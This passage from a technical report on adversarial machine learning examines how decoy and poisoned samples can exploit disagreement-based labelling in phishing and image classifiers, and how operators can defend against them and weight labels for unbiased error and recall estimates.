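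| Decoys in the region | Yield inside the region | Attacks found, disagreement sampling | Attacks found, random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 7.9 | 1.25 |
| 35 | 33% | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 17% | 2.1 | 1.04 |
| 300 | 7% | 0.9 | 0.78 |

Disagreement sampling is efficient because it concentrates labels on 7% of the pool, but this also makes each decoy in that region about 14 times as damaging as it would be under random labelling. An attacker needs 35 decoys to halve the yield in the region, compared with 500 to halve the yield of random labelling.

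Disagreement sampling still finds slightly more attacks than random labelling in the last row, but it finds fewer if the pool has a fixed size. When 300 of the 500 stored samples are decoys, the other 200 include only about ten attacks, and disagreement sampling finds 0.4 attacks per round, compared with 0.5 for random labelling.

Decoys can also mislead the operator about whether there is an attack. With 300 decoys added to the original pool, the labelled samples include no attacks in about 40% of rounds, and the operator might dismiss a justified alarm as false. Decoys that the primary model wrongly blocks lower its measured precision, so the operator could instead wrongly confirm drift and replace a working model with one trained on 25 labels.

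A flood of 300 decoys is easy to notice because the region grows from 7% of the pool to 42%. If the decoys are close copies of one another, a reviewer could label one and apply that label to the rest, then use the region's other 11 labels to find about seven attacks. But a real attack that resembled the decoys would be given their label too. Thirty-five decoys are harder to notice because they raise the region's share to only 13%, an increase that a larger wave of attacks could also explain.

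### What the sender needs to know

To place a decoy in the region deliberately, the sender has to predict the decisions of both the primary model and the hidden detector, and never learns whether the decoy landed there. Ordinary legitimate samples fall in the region 2.5% of the time, so a sender who knew nothing about the detector would have to send about 12,000 of them to place 300. Sending fewer would require a rough idea of which features the detector uses, or a substitute model trained on similar data.

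Secrecy gives less protection in the part of the region that holds blocked samples. A sender can see that the filter has blocked a harmless page, and a hidden detector that is accurate on legitimate pages will probably accept it. This puts the page in the region even though the sender knows nothing about the detector's features. Operators could limit the effect by capping the share of labels that goes to blocked samples.

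An attacker who knows the model can work out which samples uncertainty sampling will favour. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps the attacker, using image classifiers that had to adapt to distorted pictures. The oracle labelled 10% of the pool over ten rounds, and planted images made up 0.5% of the pool. When the attacker knew the model, entropy selection picked 89% of the planted images in one test, least-confident selection 96% and margin selection 36%, compared with 9% for random labelling. These images had ten classes. In a phishing filter with only two classes, all three rules rank samples in the same way, so margin selection would have no advantage.

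When the attacker worked from a different model, the rules picked planted images about as often as random selection did. Zhi and colleagues found that two models were often unsure about different images, even when they performed similarly. That is encouraging for a detector hidden from attackers, although the study tested uncertainty and not disagreement.

In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) also consider an attacker less likely to know a detector fully than to know the classifier it accompanies. This argument is weaker for Predict-Detect because its feature-splitting procedure is public.

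An attacker can influence which samples are labelled by knowing only one shared component of the system. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) studied small classifiers built on a public feature extractor, a large pretrained network that turns an image or sound into a list of numbers. The attacker knew the extractor but not the classifier or the selection rule. In one test, the classifier started with 20 clean images and selected 500 more by uncertainty. These were the 500 images the attacker had planted, although ordinary images outnumbered them eight to one. Accuracy was 34%, compared with 86% without the attack.

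The labels in that test were correct. Part of the damage may come from the lost labelling budget, which left the classifier with only its 20 starting ordinary images to learn from. Retraining the extractor together with the classifier removed the effect, but Müller and Böttinger point out that this needs many labelled samples, which the operator lacks. If a primary model and a hidden detector relied on the same public extractor, keeping the rest of the detector secret might not protect the selection.

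### Planted samples in the retraining set

Planted samples can also poison the retraining set, and a selection rule can raise the attacker's share of that set. In the test by Zhi and colleagues, the attacker supplied one in 200 of the images in the pool, but about one in 22 of the labelled images under entropy selection.

The attacker wanted to plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the classifier assign a chosen class to any image containing it. The backdoor worked on 44% of test images with entropy selection and 16% with random selection. A pattern with no effect would appear to work on about 10%, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't noticeably fall, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed the backdoor.

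Predict-Detect is particularly exposed because it retrains only on the new labels. With 300 decoys in the region, about 11 of the 25 training samples would be decoys. The oracle would correctly label them legitimate, and the new hidden detector would learn that the features that made them look suspicious are normal. Later attacks that share those features would then be more likely to pass both models. Keeping the old training data would dilute the decoys, but also the few new attacks.

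Sethi and Kantardzic leave attacks on labelling and retraining to future work. They cite *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) as one of the first steps in that direction.

### Mixed selection

A different group, whose first author is also called Miller, criticised the 2014 study in *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017). They say the study's attacker places samples near the classifier's boundary, where uncertainty sampling will pick them, and they object to how much this attacker knows. To learn the exact classifier after every round of labelling, the attacker would have to probe it intensively between rounds, and would need more probing as the number of features grows. The study also assumes that the attacker knows the true joint distribution of features and classes, which would be enough to build the best possible classifier.

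They also criticise the 2014 study's oracle. As they read the study, the oracle may mislabel the attacker's samples, and the attack depends on these errors. A human expert could instead decline to label a sample that fits no known class.

Miller and colleagues ran their own simulation with an oracle that labels consistently. Their attacker still knows the current classifier and all the data available to the learner, which is part of what they had criticised. Each round, the attacker adds one sample that the classifier is uncertain about but that would do little to improve it. The learner then picks one sample from the pool, gets its label and retrains.

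They compared uncertainty sampling and random labelling with a rule based on expected utility. For each candidate x, this rule considers both possible labels and estimates how good the classifier would be after retraining on each:

U(x) = P(class 1 | x) · G(x, class 1) + P(class 2 | x) · G(x, class 2),

where G is the average probability that the retrained classifier would give to the correct class. For unlabelled samples, the current model's estimates stand in for the correct class. The rule picks the candidate with the highest U.

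Mixed selection uses expected utility (or, in another version, random labelling) with probability m and uncertainty sampling otherwise, so attackers can't tell in advance which rule will be used next. If the utility rule never selects a planted sample, a share 1 − m of the labels goes to planted samples, or about six out of 25 when m is 0.75.

The classifiers began with five labelled examples of each class and a pool of 190 samples. One dataset had two features, and the other consisted of 784-pixel images of the handwritten digits 5 and 6. Miller and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

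On the two-feature data, the attack on uncertainty sampling raised the error for the first 15 labels, but the classifier then recovered, so the attack only delayed learning. The delay was much longer on the digits, where uncertainty sampling picked the planted sample every time. The attack changed it from the best rule on that data to the worst.

Expected utility reduced the error fastest at the start and resisted the attack, but it picked too many samples from one class and ended with a worse boundary. Mixed selection largely avoided both problems. Its accuracy under attack improved as m rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while m made little difference without an attack. Random labelling also resisted the attack, but it was less accurate in the end than mixed selection on the two-feature data and did poorly on the digits when there was no attack.

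The attacker in these tests targeted only uncertainty sampling. An attacker who knew about the mixture of rules might find samples that several of them would pick. Some of the planted digits were a 5 and a 6 laid over each other. A person would probably have refused to label these, but the oracle that labelled them was a classifier trained on the whole dataset.

Both classes were equally common, which matters more for an operator who faces rare attacks. Disagreement sampling is already a mixture, since it uses 13 of the 25 labels on random samples outside the region. Decoys in the region can therefore take at most 12 labels, but the other 13 find only 0.06 attacks on average. To protect the yield as well, the mixture needs another rule that is good at finding attacks, such as searching near confirmed ones.

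In 2025, Zhi and colleagues likewise suggested randomising or combining selection rules, though they did not test this. They also suggested screening the selected samples for anomalies. In a security system, the screen would have to distinguish planted samples from new kinds of attack, which are also anomalies.

### Testing the model before accepting it

An operator can also check for damage after retraining. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) describes a system that keeps a labelled reference set hidden from attackers. The system tests each retrained model on this set and accepts it unless accuracy has dropped by more than a preset amount. If accuracy has dropped by more than that, three people independently relabel the new samples, and the system discards any on which they disagree. The selection rule picks samples from different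 clusters, far from those already labelled, which should make it harder for similar decoys to use up the labelling budget.

They tested the method on 3,000 images of airplanes and frogs. One of the 11 labellers was malicious and called every airplane a frog, while the others made mistakes 5% of the time. The method reached the target accuracy of 89% with about a third of the images labelled. The baseline, which selected images at random, stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Because the method combines a new selection rule with new checks, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

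Relabelling uses up samples as well as time. If three honest people each mislabel 5% of samples, they would disagree on about 14% of them. An operator who has found eight attacks would lose about one of them, on average, to such disagreements.

The attacks in the reference set are ones the operator already knows, so the set can't show that a retrained model has become worse at catching new attacks. Lin and colleagues update the set periodically, but this helps only after those attacks have been found and labelled. A backdoor like the one in the 2025 tests would also pass the check, because it doesn't change accuracy on ordinary samples.

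### What attackers learn over repeated rounds

Attackers can learn from the operator's repairs. In the simulation with five successive attacks, Sethi and Kantardzic assume that attackers notice when the operator retrains the primary model, because the answers to their probes change. The leak is more serious if the operator also reshuffles the features between the two models.

If attackers have learned to imitate every feature the primary model uses, those features no longer separate attacks from legitimate samples, so they drop to the bottom of the new ranking. The previously hidden features, which the attackers partly got wrong, move to the top. Assigning them alternately puts half of them into the new primary model.

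If attackers remember what they have learned, each reshuffle roughly halves the number of useful features they have never been able to probe. The phishing dataset has 46 features, so 23 are hidden at first, then about 12, 6, 3 and 1. After the fifth reshuffle, probably none would be left. Sethi and Kantardzic use the term "data nullification" for the end of this process, when attacks match legitimate samples so closely that retraining on the same features cannot separate them.

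The average gain from reshuffling, about two percentage points, hides large differences between the datasets in their test.

| Dataset, five attacks | Old division kept | Features reshuffled | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 87.7% | 90.5% | 2.9 |
| Mouse movements | 96.5% | 96.8% | 0.3 |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 94.7% | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits 0 and 8 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

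The simulated attacker probes each new model without using what it learned from earlier ones. The test therefore measures the benefit of reshuffling without its main drawback. It reasonably represents several unconnected attackers who arrive one after another, but it probably overstates the benefit of reshuffling against one persistent group.

For mouse movements, the small gain hardly justifies exposing hidden features, and the old division was 0.9 points better with a single attack. For phishing pages, the choice depends on whether the operator expects the same attackers to return. An operator with enough features could also keep a third group of features out of both models until the hidden detector stops working. The email collections could easily support this, but on phishing pages a three-way division would noticeably lower accuracy even before any attack.

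## Measuring a classifier with labels that were not drawn at random

Disagreement sampling concentrates on samples that at least one model has got wrong. Labeling these samples helps with retraining, but evaluating the primary model on them makes it look worse than it is. To measure the model's performance on ordinary traffic, an operator has to correct for the selection or label a separate random sample.

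### How selection distorts the error rate

In the running example, 25 of the 500 stored samples are attacks. If the primary model accepts all of them and makes no other mistakes, its true error rate is 5%. Disagreement sampling finds about eight attacks with 25 labels, so the model's error rate on the labelled samples would be about 32%, more than six times the true rate.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) separates this selection bias from overfitting bias, which makes a model look too good on the samples it was trained on. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the two usually have opposite effects. Active learning favours samples that are hard to predict, which raises the measured error, while overfitting lowers it. The two biases can partly cancel, but an operator has no reason to expect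 them to cancel exactly.

### False confirmation of drift

Predict-Detect uses the same labels to confirm drift and to retrain. It confirms drift if the primary model's f-measure on those labels is more than θ standard deviations below a reference value. The reference value reflects performance across all the training data, but up to half of the new labels come from the disagreement region. Sethi and Kantardzic describe no correction for this difference.

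In the running example, the system would still reach the right conclusion, because the primary model has failed. A false alarm is more of a problem, because two equally good models would each be wrong on about half of their disagreements even when nothing has changed. Suppose a false alarm goes off and the next 500 samples look like this.

| | Attacks | Legitimate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Both models block | 19 | 0 |
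| Only the primary model blocks | 3 | 3 |
| Only the hidden detector flags | 3 | 3 |
| Both models accept | 0 | 469 |

The primary model blocks 22 of the 25 attacks and wrongly blocks three legitimate samples, so its precision, recall and f-measure are all 0.88. Disagreement sampling labels all 12 disputed samples, which include three attacks the primary model blocked, three it missed and three legitimate samples it wrongly blocked. If the other 13 labels include no attacks, the measured f-measure is

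f = 2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 3 + 3) = 0.50.

With one blocked attack among the 13, the measured value is 0.57. If the reference value is 0.88 and varies only by chance between sets of 500 samples, its standard deviation is about 0.05. At θ = 1.5, the system would confirm drift after a drop of about 0.07. The measured drop is more than 0.3, so the system would replace a working model with one trained on 25 samples. It would dismiss the alarm only if at least ten of the 13 labeled samples outside the region were blocked attacks, which is practically impossible.

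Sethi and Kantardzic's main experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem, because on their artificial data the two models almost never disagree before an attack, so false alarms should be rare. The problem also disappears when the oracle labels the entire pool.

### Weighting the labels

The operator can correct the error rate by calculating it separately inside and outside the disagreement region, then weighting each result by that part's share of the pool. In the running example, the region holds 35 of the 500 samples, or 7%. If eight of the 12 labels inside it are errors and none of the 13 outside are,

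error rate = 0.07 × 8/12 + 0.93 × 0/13 ≈ 4.7%.

This is close to the true 5%, but it depends heavily on the labels outside the region. Each of those represents about 36 samples, compared with three for each label inside. If one of the 13 turns out to be an attack, the estimate rises to

0.07 × 8/12 + 0.93 × 1/13 ≈ 11.8%.

This happens in about one in 18 rounds. The estimates average exactly 5% over many rounds, but each one is either slightly too low or far too high.

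In general, the operator can divide the pool into any number of parts, or strata. If stratum h contains N_h of the N samples, and e_h of its n_h labels are errors, the stratified estimate is

error rate = Σ (N_h / N) · (e_h / n_h).

The inverse-probability estimate also covers rules that give every sample its own chance of selection. Let ρ_i be the probability that the rule selects sample i, and let e_i be 1 if the model is wrong about it and 0 otherwise. Then

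error rate = (1/N) · Σ e_i / ρ_i,

where the sum covers only the labelled samples. In the running example, ρ is 12/35 inside the region and 13/465 outside, and the two formulas give the same result.

The stratified estimate is unbiased if the operator labels at least one sample from every stratum, picks at random within each and fixes the number of labels beforehand. The inverse-probability estimate is unbiased if every sample has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Both also require correct labels and a model that has not trained on them. Precision, recall and f-measure are ratios of such estimates, so they can be biased when there are few labels, but the bias shrinks as the number grows.

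Ordinary uncertainty sampling fails the non-zero condition because it always takes the least certain samples and gives all others no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate then leaves out exactly the errors among the excluded samples. They suggest occasionally picking a sample at random instead. If the rule also changes after each label, the simple weights no longer work. For the m-th of M labels, their corrected weight is

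v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1 / ((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1),

where q_m is the chance that the rule would pick that sample at that step. The estimated error rate is the average of v_m · e_m. Under random labelling, every weight is 1.

Weighting is more precise than random labelling in the running example, despite the occasional jump to 12%. The standard deviation of the estimated error rate is 1.8 percentage points with weighting and 4.3 with 25 random labels. This advantage depends on how many of the new attacks the hidden detector flags. If it flags only a third, as in the least favourable tests on withheld features, about 17 attacks lie outside the region and the standard deviation rises to 4.9 points, slightly worse than for random labelling. In about 62% of rounds, none of those 17 attacks is labelled and the estimated error rate is around 1.6%.

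Weighting by two strata doesn't fix the false confirmation either. There is a 59% chance that the 13 labels outside the region include no attacks, in which case the weighted f-measure is still 0.50. If they include one blocked attack, it counts as about 38 attacks and raises the f-measure to 0.93. The operator can avoid this by treating the samples that both models block as a third stratum. Labelling three of these 19 samples would show that they are mostly attacks. If the other ten labels, from samples both models accept, reveal no errors, the estimate is 0.88, which is correct.

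Weights that improve measurement don't necessarily improve training. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights helped linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks. In Predict-Detect, they would bring the attacks back down to about 5% of the total training weight, undoing much of the benefit of finding more of them.

### Why recall is the hardest to estimate

To estimate recall, the operator needs to know how many attacks the primary model missed. The missed attacks that the hidden detector flagged are easy to find. Those that passed both models are harder to find because they are among the many samples that both accept, and the operator labels only a small share of these.

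Suppose a repaired primary model blocks 20 of 25 attacks, a recall of 80%. The hidden detector flags three of the other five, and both models accept the last two along with 463 legitimate samples. Even if the operator knows the label of every other sample in the pool, labeling 13 of these 465 can't give a recall estimate close to 80%. If the 13 include no attacks, which happens about 94% of the time, the estimate is 20/23, or 87%. If they include one, it counts as about 36 attacks, and the estimate falls to 34%.

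At the 95% confidence level, finding no attacks in 13 labels is also compatible with up to about 94 missed attacks among the 465 samples. With 94 missed attacks, recall would be only 17%.

Random labelling has a similar problem. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random labels needed to estimate a recall of r with a standard error of s is approximately

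n = r · (1 − r) / (s² · π).

To estimate a recall of 80% with a standard error of five percentage points, the operator needs about 64 labeled attacks. Finding them takes about 1,280 random labels if 5% of samples are attacks, and about 64,000 if 0.1% are. Estimating an overall error rate of 1% with a standard error of one percentage point takes only about 100 random labels, however rare attacks are.

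### Choosing labels for measurement

An operator can measure a classifier with far fewer labels by choosing samples for that purpose. Marchant and Rubinstein's method starts with the classifier's scores and estimates which samples are most likely to affect the chosen measure, such as the f-measure. It draws more labels from those samples, weights each label to correct for the selection, and uses the results to improve the selection of the next batch. Every sample that could affect the measure keeps some chance of being selected.

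They tested this on seven datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. One task was to decide whether records from two sources described the same item. Only about 50 of the 53,753 pairs matched, so 2,000 random labels would include about two matches. Random labelling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured informative samples. Mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so random labelling would need at least ten times as many labels to be equally precise.

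The adaptive method wasn't always the best. On 85,443 card transactions, with about 580 genuine ones for each fraud, a simpler version that never updated how it selected samples estimated the f-measure most accurately. Updating helps less when the classifier's scores already predict the labels well. On a balanced set of tweets, labelling a random sample was competitive.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) presents a method for teams that must send samples to annotators in a single batch. The method divides the data into strata, allocates labels in proportion to each stratum's size, and favours samples within each stratum that the classifier has probably misclassified. The table shows each method's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random labelling divided by that of the method. A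 value above 1 means the method is more precise than random labelling.

| Data | Model's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Favouring likely errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company's own data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
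| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

In the first row, 500 labels give about the same precision as 3,160 random ones. Favouring the wrong samples can be worse than random labelling, as in the breast cancer result, though adding strata corrected this. The figures come from selected combinations of strata and settings, so an operator who must choose these in advance may gain less. They also concern the overall error rate, which is easier to estimate than recall.

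Neither study involved attackers. Both methods use the classifier's scores to choose which samples to label, so they would rarely pick an attack that the classifier confidently accepts. Any such attack they did pick would have a very large weight, so the estimate could be badly wrong in any one round, even though it would remain unbiased in principle.

A large online platform already uses weighted samples every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. The system gives each item a sampling weight of

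(number of views) × (risk score + ε).

The small constant ε gives even items with very low risk scores a chance of being selected. If the risk model gets worse, the estimate usually becomes less precise rather than biased. This system measures how common violations are, but the same weighting would also work for measuring how many a classifier misses.

### Wrong labels in the measurement sample

Weighting also magnifies labeling mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an analyst labels 2% of legitimate samples as attacks and misses 10% of real attacks. The 13 labels outside the region then include, on average, 0.26 legitimate samples labeled as attacks and 0.05 correctly labeled attacks. A sample labeled as an attack there is about five times as likely to be legitimate as to be a real attack, yet it adds seven percentage points to the estimated error rate. The operator should have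 a second person check any such label before acting on the estimate.

Dobi and colleagues do something similar. When their measure jumps, they relabel the same items and send those with the most influence on the estimate to experts. They also give a correction for known error rates. If m is the measured share of violations, t the share of real violations that the labeller recognises and u the share of harmless items it wrongly labels as violations, then

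true share = (m − u) / (t − u).

As with the analyst's mistakes, u matters most when violations are rare.

People may also miss more attacks when attacks are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this effect on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the cases were positive. Labellers received feedback on cases with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% were positive. They conclude that adjusting this share, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and recalibrating those probabilities can reduce missed positives. Because attacks that both models and the analyst miss would make recall look too high, this suggests that a security operator could mix known attacks into the analysts' work and leave them out of the estimate.

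### A separate audit sample

A random audit sample is a set of samples that the operator draws uniformly from all traffic, labels and never uses for training. It needs no weights and works for any performance measure, and decoys in the disagreement region have no special influence on it. Most importantly, it can fairly test the retrained model. The operator could instead reweight the labels chosen for training, which requires no extra labeling, but those can fairly test only the old model because the retrained model has already trained on them.

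However, a small audit sample contains few attacks. Suppose an operator can label 25 samples a week and conditions stay as in the running example. If five labels go to the audit and 20 to disagreement sampling, attacks found for retraining fall from 7.9 to 6.6 a week. The five audit labels include no attacks in 77% of weeks, so the operator can't confirm or dismiss an alarm from them alone.

After a year, the operator has 260 audit labels, which include 13 attacks on average. If the error rate is 1%, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.6 percentage points. If recall is 80%, the standard error is still 11 points. At an attack rate of 1%, the audit would contain fewer than three attacks on average, too few for a useful estimate of recall.

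In the example with the repaired model, drawing all five weekly labels from samples that both models accept would cut the standard error of recall after a year to about six points. This assumes the operator knows accurately how many attacks are in the rest of the traffic. The labels would no longer be a random sample of all traffic, so the operator would have to weight them to estimate anything else.

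Both calculations assume that the attacks and the models stay the same all year, which is unlikely under adversarial drift. If they change, the year's results give the average performance of the models used that year. The operator can also run the current model on the stored audit samples, but that mainly measures its performance on past attacks. For this week's attacks, the operator has only five audit labels and the reweighted training labels.
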